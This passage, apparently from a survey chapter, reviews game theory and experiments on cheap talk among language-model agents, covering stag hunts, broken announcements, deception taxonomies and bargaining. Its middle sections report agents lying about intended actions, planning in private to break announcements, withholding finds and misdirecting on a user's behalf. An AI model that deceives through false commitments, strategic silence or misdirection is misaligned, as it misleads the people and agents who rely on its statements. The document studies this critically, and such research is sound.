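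Aumann's argument could explain this, since an agent that expects selfish partners to say "stag" anyway has little reason to trust the word. But stag is also riskier here, because it is the better choice only if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to join in, and the assigned personalities alone could make agents suspicious. In a single round with the same payoffs, GPT-4o's mixed pairs cooperated less after talking, but over ten rounds they ended up cooperating more with English than with any other kind of message.

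### When one hunter lies

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) replaced one of the four hunters with a program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare, whereas everyone in Madmoun and Lahlou's groups was free to keep their word. Computer scientists call such a saboteur Byzantine, after a puzzle about treacherous generals. Each condition had 20 games of five rounds.

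Even with no saboteur, all four agents hunted stag in only 77% of rounds. Individual cooperation fell from 98% in the first round to 85% by the fifth. With the saboteur, the group could never succeed, because catching a stag takes all four agents. The other three cooperated 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, then between 27% and 43% for the rest of the game. Each time one of them chose stag after the first betrayal, it gave up a guaranteed 3 points and got nothing in return.

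El Mir and colleagues classed a model as defection-prone if it switched to hare for good after the first betrayal in more than half of its games, and as cooperation-persistent otherwise. In the original group, Mixtral switched for good in 13 of 13 games and DeepSeek in 19 of 19, compared with 2 of 15 for Qwen and 3 of 13 for Llama. The defection-prone pair earned 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for the cooperation-persistent pair. In a fifth-round explanation, Qwen wrote that a player had kept hunting hares, but that the repeated cooperative words might be a sign of growing trust.

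The labels fit some models better than others. Mixtral and Qwen kept the same label in every group tested, although Qwen came close to the dividing line in one, switching permanently in 7 of 15 games. GPT-4o was defection-prone in groups of four but cooperation-persistent in groups of five and six. In 12 of its 27 games in groups of four, it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. These games count as permanent switches under the classification, so the defection-prone label covers both retaliation and initial caution, which are different dispositions.

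Persistence isn't always a mistake, either. In another condition, the saboteur hunted hare only half the time. If the other three had always hunted stag, the group would have succeeded in about half the rounds and each of them would have averaged 5 points, well above the 3 from hunting hare. The group actually succeeded in 12% of rounds, and the three averaged 2.37 points. The models that quickly gave up on stag lowered the group's scores the most.

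The same paper varied who could read each word, this time without a saboteur. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words, and in a star, the outer agents saw only the hub's. When the prompt explained these limits, the group succeeded in 5% of rounds in the ring and none in the star. When the researchers hid the same words without telling the agents, the group succeeded in 100% of rounds in the ring and 80% in the star. The researchers conclude that the agents worried about what they couldn't see.

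The prompts may have produced some of that worry. Agents who knew about the limits were also told to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The uninformed agents weren't told how many players there were. Even when everyone could see every word, success was 70% with the informed agents' prompt and 100% with the uninformed agents' prompt, so the wording itself mattered.

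### Steadier play, and whether it is cooperation

The largest experiment asks a different question, which is whether messages make an agent stick to one action. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 pairs of agents for ten rounds each. They used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and both agents in a pair were copies of the same model. There were four games:

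- the prisoner's dilemma
- the stag hunt
- snowdrift, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other
- harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the other does.

The prompts framed each game in six ways, for example as a market rivalry, a friendship or a neutral interaction. That makes 96 combinations of model, game and framing, each with 100 silent pairs and 100 talking pairs.

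Before each action, the talking agents exchanged one short sentence each. They wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to the other within a round. The prompt forbade them to disclose which action they would take, so their messages could express goodwill or resolve but weren't supposed to announce an action, as Susan's "stag" did.

The measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. On average it fell from 63.8% in silence to 18.9% with messages. After correction for the number of tests, switching fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations and rose in five. Two of the models account for most of the average:

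| Model | Switching in silence | Switching with messages | Significant falls, of 24 | Significant rises, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% | 24 | 0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% | 24 | 0 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% | 10 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% | 13 | 3 |

Qwen and Granite switched actions far more often than an agent tossing a coin every round, which would switch half of the time. Most of their silent agents alternated between the two actions for all ten rounds. Qwen did so even in harmony, where one action is always better. In most of the harmony and snowdrift pairs that alternated perfectly, both agents changed together, so they weren't taking turns benefiting.

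This looks more like a tendency not to repeat the last letter than like strategy, since every action was just "A" or "B". Lorè and colleagues say that such a tendency would fit the pattern, but they didn't vary how the prompt presented earlier rounds or swap the labels. In the games with communication, a sentence separates one letter from the next, which might be enough to break the tendency. For Falcon and Gemma, which didn't show such an extreme pattern, the average reduction was about 11 percentage points.

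All five reversals involved Falcon or Gemma and occurred when the prompt described the players as close friends or colleagues. Gemma's were in the stag hunt and harmony games, where it seldom switched even without messages, so messages could do little to reduce its instability but could still increase it.

A low switching rate does not by itself show cooperation, because an agent that defects in all ten rounds has a switching rate of zero, just like one that always cooperates. In this experiment, though, the agents also cooperated more with messages than without. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative choices rose from 58.6% to 82.1%, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 per round, where mutual cooperation yields 3. In the stag hunt, choices of stag rose from 70.6% to 89.1%. That gain came almost entirely from Qwen and Granite. Falcon and Gemma already chose stag about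 nine times in ten without messages, and they barely changed.

The rise in the prisoner's dilemma is consistent with the theory, because these agents played repeatedly and didn't know when the game would end. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. A defector gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If players expect at least one more round on average, a player can't expect to gain by defecting, so lasting cooperation is an equilibrium, as is constant defection. Talk can then help them settle on the better equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.

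An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), shows why the choice of measure matters. Lorè and Heydari ran the same four models through the repeated prisoner's dilemma and measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round strayed from a smooth curve. With Qwen in the business framing, the typical deviation fell from 0.41 to less than 0.01 when agents could talk. Whole populations alternating in step would produce a deviation as high as 0.41. But if half of the agents had alternated in the opposite order, the average would have been perfectly smooth while every agent kept switching. The later paper avoids this problem by following each agent.

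### Does the meaning matter, or just the text?

To measure the messages' effect, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 decisions from the games with messages. They kept the earlier history fixed, changed only the text shown just before the choice, and recorded the model's probabilities of choosing A and B. They used these probabilities to calculate expected switching between rounds. For example, a model with a 90% chance of choosing A in one round and an 80% chance in the next would switch with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%.

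In some replays, the text was an irrelevant passage about the sky being blue and seven being odd. In others, it was a real message attributed to the wrong agent. The table gives the reduction in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with showing no text at that moment. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
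| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, presented as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, presented as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, irrelevant text steadied play more than half as much as the partner's real message did. For Falcon, it steadied play at least as much. In Gemma and Granite, the latest real message didn't make play any steadier. So where messages do steady play at the moment of choice, much of the effect doesn't require a meaningful message.

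The models did respond to the content, however. Irrelevant text, such as a remark about the sky, made all four switch more often when it seemed to come from the partner, perhaps because it made the partner hard to predict. Compared with irrelevant text, a real message reduced switching by 21 points in Qwen and by 5 to 10 in the others. These larger figures overstate the benefit of a real message, because they partly reflect the extra switching that irrelevant text caused.

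When the messages were swapped, Qwen's own sentence, presented as its partner's, worked as well as the partner's actual sentence. The partner was another copy of Qwen, so the two probably wrote much the same thing. Qwen seems to have benefited from receiving a relevant sentence presented as its partner's, without needing to learn anything specific about what that partner would do.

These replays can't show how much each cause contributed to the 45-point fall in the full games, because they remove only the latest message and leave all the earlier ones in the history. Granite's switching, for example, fell by 73.5 points over whole games, but deleting the latest message made almost no difference. A direct test would require complete games in which agents receive irrelevant text every round, which the researchers didn't run.

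They tested content more directly by inserting one of two standard sentences. In one, the partner said it intended to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome, and in the other it said it would put its own score first. The effect depended on what the partner had just done. In Gemma, the selfish sentence raised expected switching by 12 points compared with the friendly one if the partner had last played A, and lowered it by 24 points if the partner had last played B. Since A was the cooperative action, one explanation is that Gemma's choice was easier when the partner's words and actions matched. Such opposite effects can cancel out when averaged over all situations, which may be why Gemma's real messages seemed to have no effect.

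The researchers also looked inside Qwen and Falcon for a pattern of activity that distinguished the friendly sentence from the selfish one. When they removed this pattern at layer 22 of 28 while Qwen chose its actions in the prisoner's dilemma, switching rose from 6% to 70%, and Qwen went back to alternating with high confidence. Qwen therefore seems to rely on something related to the content of the messages, although the researchers didn't check whether removing a random pattern would have the same effect in complete games.

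Buscemi and colleagues separated text from meaning in another way, by replacing sentences with lists of ten numbers. Some lists came from the other agent and some from a random number generator. In one-shot games, an agent's choice was significantly related to the numbers it received in 21 of 60 testable cases when the prompt told the sender to communicate, in 23 of 57 when the prompt only asked the sender for numbers, and in none of 53 when the numbers came from the random generator. Chance alone would produce about three significant cases in each group.

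The receivers thus seem to have used information in the agents' numbers, whether or not the senders meant to communicate. The senders often repeated figures from the payoff table, such as 5 in harmony and 4 in the stag hunt. But random numbers, which no agent had sent, could also affect behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of cooperative Mistral agents cooperated only about 60% of the time when they received random numbers, compared with at least 85% under every other condition.

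## Broken promises and withheld information

El Mir and colleagues programmed their saboteur to lie, but language models also say one thing and do another without being programmed to. Seyedin and colleagues saw agents lie about how much they meant to cooperate, and the simulated leaders in Payne's nuclear crises sometimes signalled one move and made another. Researchers tend to call all of this deception, a word that covers several kinds of behaviour, and a method that detects one kind can easily miss the others.

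### Four things called deception

Suppose Susan and Roberto fish the same lake. Susan was out alone at dawn and saw a large shoal off the north shore. She might do any of four things when they next meet:

| What Susan does | What to call it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Says "There's nothing off the north shore" | False report | What she saw |
| Says "I'll take two fish today", already means to take five, and does | Announcement she means to break | Her plan and her catch |
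| Says "I'll take two" and means it, then takes five after hearing that Roberto will take none | Change of mind | Her plan and her catch |
| Doesn't mention the shoal | Silence | What she saw, and whether Roberto expected to hear about it |

Roberto hears the same announcement and sees the same catch whether Susan planned to take five all along or changed her mind. Only a record of her plan can show which happened. If she changed her mind, she wasn't deceiving anyone when she spoke, although Roberto may be just as badly off.

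Whether silence misleads depends on what Roberto expects. If he thinks Susan reports whatever she finds, he concludes that she found nothing, and her silence misleads him as well as a lie would. If he expects no report, her silence gives him no new false belief. If he knows that she reports empty shores but not good ones, he can infer from her silence that she found the shoal.

Susan could also mislead with a true statement, such as "I didn't catch a thing up there", when she never cast a line. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of models playing the hidden-role game Among Us, counts such remarks as deception, along with false claims and hidden information. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication from omission, and misstated beliefs from false commitments. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis, reviews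 50 benchmarks and finds that they concentrate on fabrication and neglect omission and misleading truths.

### Breaking an assigned promise

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, from April 2026, Shi and colleagues tested nine models on six one-shot games with three to five players. Only one player in each game was a language model. Its prompt stated what it had publicly announced and what the others had announced, told it to maximise its payout, and asked for its action. One game was the diner's dilemma described earlier. The others were:

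- a public goods game, in which each player has 5 tokens, and the experimenters multiply contributions by 1.5 and split them equally
- a fishing game, in which each player catches up to 5 fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 3 per player
- the weakest link, in which each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice their own
- the volunteer's dilemma, in which a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, or −5 if nobody volunteers
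- the El Farol bar game, in which going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half of the players go and −5 otherwise, while staying home pays 0.

On average, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B deviated least often (29.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash most often (68.2%).

The average rate of 56.6% is lower than the rate for a model that ignored its own announcements. The researchers paired every announcement the model could have made with every situation the other players' announcements could create. A model that looked only at the others' announcements would choose the same action in a given situation, whatever it had supposedly announced itself. That action would differ from its announcement half of the time in the three games with two actions and five times out of six in the three games with six, for an overall rate of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini matched this exactly,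 with 50% in each two-action game and 83% in each six-action game. The lower average across models suggests that their announcements modestly influenced their actions, not that they are drawn to breaking promises.

The paper also sorts deviations by who gains from them. In the three-player fishing game, for example, the lake collapses if the total catch exceeds 9. The model has announced 2 fish and the other two players 4 each. If all three keep their word, the total is 10, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the model takes 1 fish instead, the lake survives and the model gets 1 rather than 0. This deviation is "win-win", because the model gains and the group is no worse off. Taking no fish would also save the lake but leave the model with nothing, so it counts as "altruistic".

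| Kind of deviation | Model's payoff | Group's outcome | How often models took it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | same or better | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | same or lower | better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | same or lower | same or worse | 19.3% |

One scenario can offer several kinds of deviation, so the rates don't add up to 100%. The sorting also assumes that the other players keep their word, a questionable assumption in a study of promise-breaking. The paper uses the label "win-win" loosely in places. For example, it applies the label when a player who has promised to volunteer backs out because someone else has promised too, and gets 1 instead of 0.

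Shi and colleagues take the gap between 72.9% and 38.4% as a sign that most models prefer deviations that don't hurt the group. The choice of games may explain it better. In the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, every profitable deviation hurts the group, and the paper's per-game results imply that the models took about 70% of those opportunities. The weakest link game helps lower the average. Suppose a player has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 4. Keeping to 5 yields a payoff of 2. Dropping to 3 yields 3 but lowers the group's minimum, so it is selfish, while dropping to 4 yields 4 and hurts nobody. Whenever this game offers a selfish deviation, it also offers a more profitable win-win one, so even a completely self-interested player would turn the selfish one down.

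A more basic problem is that the models had promised nothing. The experimenters wrote the announcements, including some that no sensible player would want to keep. In the fishing example, keeping the promise to take 2 fish ruins everyone, so taking 1 instead is hardly a betrayal.

The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would have the same opportunities. They add that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own as well, though this is a guess. People often feel bound by their own promises but not at all by promises someone else wrote for them.

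The objection may also explain why so many of the models' explanations showed no awareness of breaking a promise, though this pattern was less general than the paper concludes. Across all nine models, 54% of explanations left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging any change. The figure was 85% for GPT-5-mini and 89% for GPT-5-nano. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acknowledged the change in most of their explanations, if only in neutral words such as "adjusting".

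Some explanations also describe the game incorrectly. In several of the paper's examples, the model treats the catches that others have announced as fish they have already caught. If it acts on that mistake, its choice doesn't involve weighing whether to trust anyone.

### Announcements the models wrote themselves

Agents sometimes break their own announcements. In the resource game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents can declare future attacks, and they deceived others even when the researchers hadn't given them permission to lie. Permission to lie mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing.

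*When Agents Lie*, from July 2026, gives a fuller answer. Shi and colleagues used the same six games, but had five agents play together for ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan and then its own announcement. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The table covers groups of five copies of one model, with 20 runs per game. The first number is the share of announcements that agents broke, and the number in brackets is the share of those broken announcements that already differed from the private plan.

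| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% (32.3%) | 36.6% (73.8%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) | 65.7% (87.0%) |
| Fishing | 74.2% (54.2%) | 53.8% (89.2%) | 10.1% (27.7%) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) | 87.6% (94.6%) |
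| Weakest link | 15.3% (75.8%) | 0% (none broken) | 25.0% (75.2%) |

The paper attributes the range from 0% to 98.6% to "the same model", but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Each model's rate still varied enormously from game to game, so a single deception score for a model would mean little.

Payoffs explain some of the variation. In the weakest-link game, an agent that plans to make little effort gains nothing if the others make more, so it has no reason to mislead them into doing so. Claude's agents all announced the maximum effort and delivered it in every round. In the diner's dilemma, a diner saves 1.20 each time someone else orders the cheap dish, whatever the diner orders. An announcement of "cheap" is therefore no evidence of what an agent will order, as with promises in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT's agents nearly always announced "cheap" and ordered "expensive", and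 they earned 2.00 each, the same as if all five had openly ordered the expensive dish.

Llama's agents broke their announcements just as often in that game, but in the opposite direction, announcing "expensive" and then ordering "cheap". They earned 2.99 on average, almost the full 3.00 for mutual cooperation. The rate of broken promises therefore can't distinguish these agents, who cooperated, from the group that cheated.

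Llama's agents didn't profit by claiming to be selfish and then cooperating in the diner's dilemma, since a diner who really had ordered the expensive dish while the others ordered cheap ones would have earned 6.80. Llama's behaviour in other games suggests a habit of announcing the opposite of its plan. In the bar game, its agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home. They may have hoped to scare the others off, but the bar was empty in 199 of 200 rounds, although two agents could have gone and earned 10 each. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, nearly all of Llama's agents promised to volunteer and none did. If everyone knew about such a habit, they could read "expensive" as "cheap", and the announcements would be as informative as honest ones. But Llama's agents rated their trust in one another at only 1.07 out of 5 in the diner's dilemma, even though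 they cooperated almost perfectly.

Across all 18 combinations of model and game, about 79% of the broken announcements already differed from the private plan. The clearest exception is GPT in the volunteer's dilemma, where the figure was 4.5%. Shi describes an agent that honestly announces it will volunteer, hears that others will too, and then decides its sacrifice is unnecessary. This is the change of mind in Susan's third case, and it can do as much damage as a planned lie. If every agent that announced it would volunteer reasons this way, nobody volunteers and everyone gets −5. GPT's agents averaged −0.73 per round, worse than the 0 each could have guaranteed by volunteering every time.

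Some agents became more honest over the ten rounds, but that didn't always make them more cooperative. In the public goods game, both GPT and Claude broke nearly all of their announcements in the first round and less than a tenth of them in the last. An agent in this game earns 5 on average if nobody contributes, plus half a point for each token the average agent contributes. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents were contributing about two tokens each by the end. GPT's ended at 5.03, so its agents were contributing almost nothing and had mostly stopped promising to contribute.

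### Mixed groups

The same study put one or two agents of one model among agents of another. The largest lasting losses came in the diner's dilemma. These are the average payoffs per round when the odd one out spoke first:

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Llama, 4 GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| 1 Llama, 4 Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| 1 GPT, 4 Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| 1 Claude, 4 Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
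| 1 Claude, 4 GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The diners split the bill equally. The cheap dish is worth 5 to the person who eats it and the expensive one 10, so in any round a diner who orders cheap ends up 5 points behind one who orders expensive. For example, when one diner orders cheap and four order expensive, the total is 34 and everyone pays 6.80, so the payoffs are −1.80 and 3.20. An average gap of 1.55 therefore means the Llama agent ordered cheap about 31 percentage points more often than the GPT agents around it.

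Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences in how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, so it orders the cheap option when the others say they will. GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk, so they announce the cheap option but order the expensive one, whatever Llama has announced. Each model does tolerably well among its own copies, but when the models play together, Llama consistently loses. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

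The account is plausible, but the study's other results fit it badly. In the all-Llama groups, agents ordered cheap after everyone had announced "expensive", so their cooperation can't depend on believing promises to cooperate. A lone Llama agent also broke about half of its own announcements, which suggests that it didn't treat them as commitments. Results were mixed on how often each side's orders matched the other side's announcements. With four GPT agents, Llama's orders matched their announcements slightly more often than theirs matched Llama's (52% against 43%). With four Claude agents, where Llama lost most, Llama's orders matched their announcements less often than theirs matched Llama's (55% against 80%).

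Llama may order the cheap meal more often than the other two models, and a diner who does so loses money when the others never do. Running the same mixed groups without announcements would show how much of the gap depends on them, but every group in the study had announcements.

When the lone Llama agent spoke last, its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. The researchers suggest that hearing more announcements made it more trusting. But all agents see every announcement before they order, so speaking last gives an agent extra information only when it chooses its own announcement.

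The full results also include a reversal, in which two Llama agents joined three GPT agents and Llama earned 2.85 more per round than GPT. To produce these payoffs, GPT would have had to order the cheap option about 90% of the time, far more often than it did in its other groups without Llama majorities. Unless that row of the results is mislabeled, which model exploits the other depends on more than which models are present.

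A payoff gap doesn't always mean that one agent exploited the others. The conference abstract by Shi and colleagues gives 5.00 points as the largest gap, and the paper describes the gaps in the bar game as small, but its full results include a gap of 8.51 in that game. A lone Claude agent, speaking last among four Llama agents, earned 8.55 per round while each of them earned about 0.04. The Llama agents kept announcing that they would go to the bar and then staying home, and Claude mostly went anyway. This didn't lower their payoffs, because they earned 0 at home with or without Claude. In the diner's dilemma, however, replacing one of five Llama agents with Claude cut the others' payoff from 2.99 to 1.95.

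Groups of GPT and Claude had no gap in the diner's dilemma, since both models ordered the expensive dish almost every time. In the first round, about nine in ten agents announced "cheap". According to the paper, all of them were truthfully announcing "expensive" by the fourth round, and trust had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. This can't be true of every such group, because when one Claude agent spoke first among four GPT agents, the GPT agents broke 66% of their announcements over the ten rounds, more than they could have if they had stopped after three. Where trust did rise, the agents were still ordering the expensive dish and had only become honest about it.

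### Planning to say nothing

Agents in these games had to make an announcement, and in the repeated games they had to write a plan first. Shi suggests that if a protocol provides a stage for planning deception, agents will use it. So the experiment's design might partly explain the high share of planned deviations.

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a 2026 workshop paper by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, studies this question with a survival game that has no payoff table and no required announcement. Four copies of GPT-5.4 explore four regions arranged in a ring and supply a shared settlement. The settlement starts with 10 food and 8 water, uses one of each per round, and dies if either runs out. The game lasts ten rounds, so the settlement cannot survive unless the agents bring more water. Each agent sees only what happens in its own region. In each round, it writes a private plan, may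 send one public message and one private message, and then moves, gathers, deposits or stays put.

The prompts never mention honesty or deception. Each agent has a one-sentence goal. The goal of "aligned" agents is to ensure that the settlement survives, and the goal of "competitive" agents is to finish with the most resources. Mixed groups have two aligned agents, one competitive agent, and one whose goal is to visit every region. The researchers ran each kind of group 50 times.

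They compared each message with a log of what its sender had personally observed. A message was deceptive if it claimed something absent from the log, denied that anything notable had happened when something had, or was vague about a large find. Surprisingly, the groups with a common goal had the highest rate:

| Group | Deceptive share of checkable messages |
|---|---|
| All aligned | 28.65% |
| All competitive | 21.65% |
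| Mixed | 19.31% |

The classifier probably overstates the aligned agents' dishonesty. If an agent in the forest hears that there is water at the river and passes this on, the classifier counts the message as a fabrication, even if it is true, because the agent hasn't been to the river. Agents trying to save a settlement together have good reason to relay such news. Fabrications were also two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones. The researchers link this to the settlement's shrinking supplies, but agents also have more second-hand news to repeat in later rounds.

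Measuring deception per message also makes agents who keep quiet look better. Competitive agents withdrew from the conversation and kept what they found to themselves. When the researchers measured deception per opportunity instead, the difference between aligned and competitive groups grew from 0.65 to 2.22 standard deviations. The competitive agents looked even more honest by that measure, but they may only have been saying less.

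To find deception that involved no false message, the researchers had another model compare each agent's private plan with what the agent then did. If an agent planned to withhold information and then sent nothing, the round counted as premeditated deception. Competitive agents engaged in premeditated deception in 24.65% of rounds and impulsive deception, which the plan hadn't mentioned, in 6.15%. For aligned agents, the figures were 4.75% and 20.10%. Some of that last figure could also come from agents honestly relaying news, since they would have no reason to plan a deception.

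Between 61% and 93% of the premeditated rounds, depending on the group, contained no deceptive message. Shi and colleagues conclude that when agents are free to stay silent, planned deception shifts from false commitments to withholding information, which a check of messages can't detect. But "deception" is too strong a word for some of this. Nobody had asked a competitive agent to report its finds, and the others could see that reports were optional. Its silence, like Susan's about the shoal when Roberto isn't expecting to hear from her, keeps an advantage but may not create a false belief.

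Agents can also withhold information while talking. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for an employee called Alice had to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting the task done. Most of them deceived others, more often by misdirection than by false claims. Sixty-six agents misdirected without making any specific false claim, so a check for false statements would have missed them all. Adding an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf made almost no difference to how many agents made false claims (28 of 100 in one condition and 30 in the other).

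The survival game shows that planned deception can take another form when agents don't have to speak. It doesn't show whether asking for a plan creates the deception, because its agents write one every round. It also differs from the repeated games in the model, goals, payoffs and kinds of message, any of which could have caused the change in form. An experiment could separate the effect of planning from that of being allowed to stay silent by making announcements optional in the diner's dilemma and asking for a plan in only half of the games.

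## Multi-turn talk and bargaining

Most of the players discussed so far spoke once and then acted. A single cheap-talk message can be worthless, but game theorists have found two reasons why a multi-turn exchange can do better. Players can use messages to make a random choice that neither of them controls, and the chance that a conversation will continue can make a speaker more honest at the start.

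### A coin toss made of words

Susan and Roberto still want to eat together, but now she prefers the Thai restaurant and he prefers the Italian one. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes:

| | Roberto: Thai | Roberto: Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: Thai | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Susan: Italian | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, but neither is the obvious choice if the players can't talk. In a third equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine, and each gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 they would get by meeting at the other's favourite.

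If only Susan can speak, she says "Thai", Roberto does best to follow, and she gets the higher payoff. If both can speak, they can share the advantage. They each announce 0 or 1 at the same time, then go to the Thai restaurant if the numbers match and the Italian one if they don't. As long as either player picks at random, the numbers match half of the time whatever the other says. Neither player can therefore bias this jointly controlled lottery, which gives each of them an average payoff of 1.5. The loser has no reason to ignore the result, because going to the other restaurant alone gives a payoff of 0 instead of 1. However, the lottery can only choose between equilibria, so it can't produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

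The lottery fails in an ordinary chat because people take turns. If Susan announces 1 first, Roberto answers 0 and they eat Italian every time. Lorè and colleagues' agents sent their messages simultaneously, as a lottery requires, but Shi and colleagues' agents spoke in a fixed order, so the last one could have chosen the result. One remedy is for Susan to send her number in a sealed envelope, or its cryptographic equivalent, and open it after Roberto answers. They also need a rule for what happens if she sees she has lost and refuses to open it.

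Even with simultaneous messages, the numbers have to be random. If Susan says 1 in 70% of cases and Roberto knows it, he can say 0 and get his restaurant 70% of the time. An AI agent that favoured one number could be exploited in the same way.

### Talking with a listener who has nothing to tell

Lotteries can also help a listener learn more, even when only the speaker has private information. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, proved that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message in such cases. They worked out the possible equilibrium payoffs for every two-person game in which one side is better informed. Roughly speaking, at each step of the conversation, either the informed player reveals something or the two players use a lottery to decide how to continue. When the informed player reveals something, she must be indifferent between the messages she might send.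 Some results require a conversation with no fixed limit on its length.

In 2004 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan applied this idea to the Crawford–Sobel model, in which the sender wants an action that is higher than the state by her bias b. Take b = 0.1. With one message, the sender can use at most two intervals, with a cut at 0.3, and the receiver's average squared error is 0.0308. Now let her first say whether the state is below 0.2. If it isn't, a jointly controlled lottery gives her a 5/9 chance of sending a second informative message. (Each player could name a number from 1 to 9, with five of the nine possible remainders of the sum, after division by 9, counting as a success.)

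| What happens | State lies between | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| She says "low" | 0 and 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "Not low", lottery succeeds, "middle" | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 |
| "Not low", lottery succeeds, "high" | 0.4 and 1 | 0.7 |
| "Not low", lottery fails | 0.2 and 1 | 0.6 |

A sender whose state is 0.2 wants an action of 0.3. If she says "low", the action is 0.1 and her squared loss is 0.04. If she says "not low", she has a 5/9 chance of getting 0.3 and a 4/9 chance of getting 0.6, which has a squared loss of 0.09. Her expected loss is again 0.04, so she is indifferent. Senders with lower states prefer to say "low", because the risk of a failed lottery deters them from saying "not low". If a second message were certain, the sender at 0.2 would always say "not low", and the first cut would have to move.

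Neither player could run this lottery alone. The receiver would always want a second message, since it can only give him more information, and so would a sender whose state is just above 0.2. The arrangement is also fragile, because two agents in an open chat might well keep talking after a failed lottery. The receiver would still like to hear more, and the equilibrium survives only because both players treat any later message as babbling.

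The gain here is small, because the receiver's error falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and a longer conversation cannot reduce it further. Conversation matters more when interests diverge more. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) explain in *Straight Talk* that Krishna and Morgan's second round raises the largest bias at which talk can be informative from 1/4 to 1/√8, or about 0.354. At these higher biases, the sender first says whether the state is in the middle or near one of the ends. If it is near an end, a lottery decides whether she may say which one. She has little reason to lie at that point, since even a strongly biased sender doesn't want an action meant for the top when the state is near the bottom.

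Chen and colleagues also show that for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, each extra round allows a further improvement. Their proof covers only conversations in which at most one message and one lottery result at each stage lead to more talk. It assumes the same evenly distributed states and squared losses as the example. Once the bias reaches 1/2, even a neutral mediator who passed messages between the players could not improve on babbling.

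### Trades that bargainers miss

In bargaining, each side usually knows something the other doesn't. Suppose Susan is selling a bicycle to Roberto. The least she would accept and the most he would pay are their reservation values. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each player knows only their own. Susan submits a sealed asking price and Roberto submits a sealed bid at the same time. They trade only if his bid is at least as high as her asking price, and the price is the midpoint between the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed this sealed-bid double auction in 1983.

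Roberto shouldn't bid his full value. Raising his bid slightly wins a few more trades, but it also raises the price of all the trades he would have made anyway. If Susan's asking prices start at 1/4 and are evenly spread above that, these two effects balance when the gap between his value and his bid is half the gap between his bid and 1/4. If his value is v, he bids (2/3)v + 1/12. Susan reasons the same way and asks (2/3)c + 1/4 if her value is c. His bid reaches her price only when v − c is at least 1/4, so they miss every trade worth less than that.

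For example, if Roberto values the bicycle at 0.8 and Susan values it at 0.4, he bids 0.617, she asks 0.517, and they trade at 0.567. If she values it at 0.6 instead, she asks 0.65, which is more than his bid, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. In this linear equilibrium, they make 56% of the trades that would benefit both. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so they still get 84% of the possible gains.

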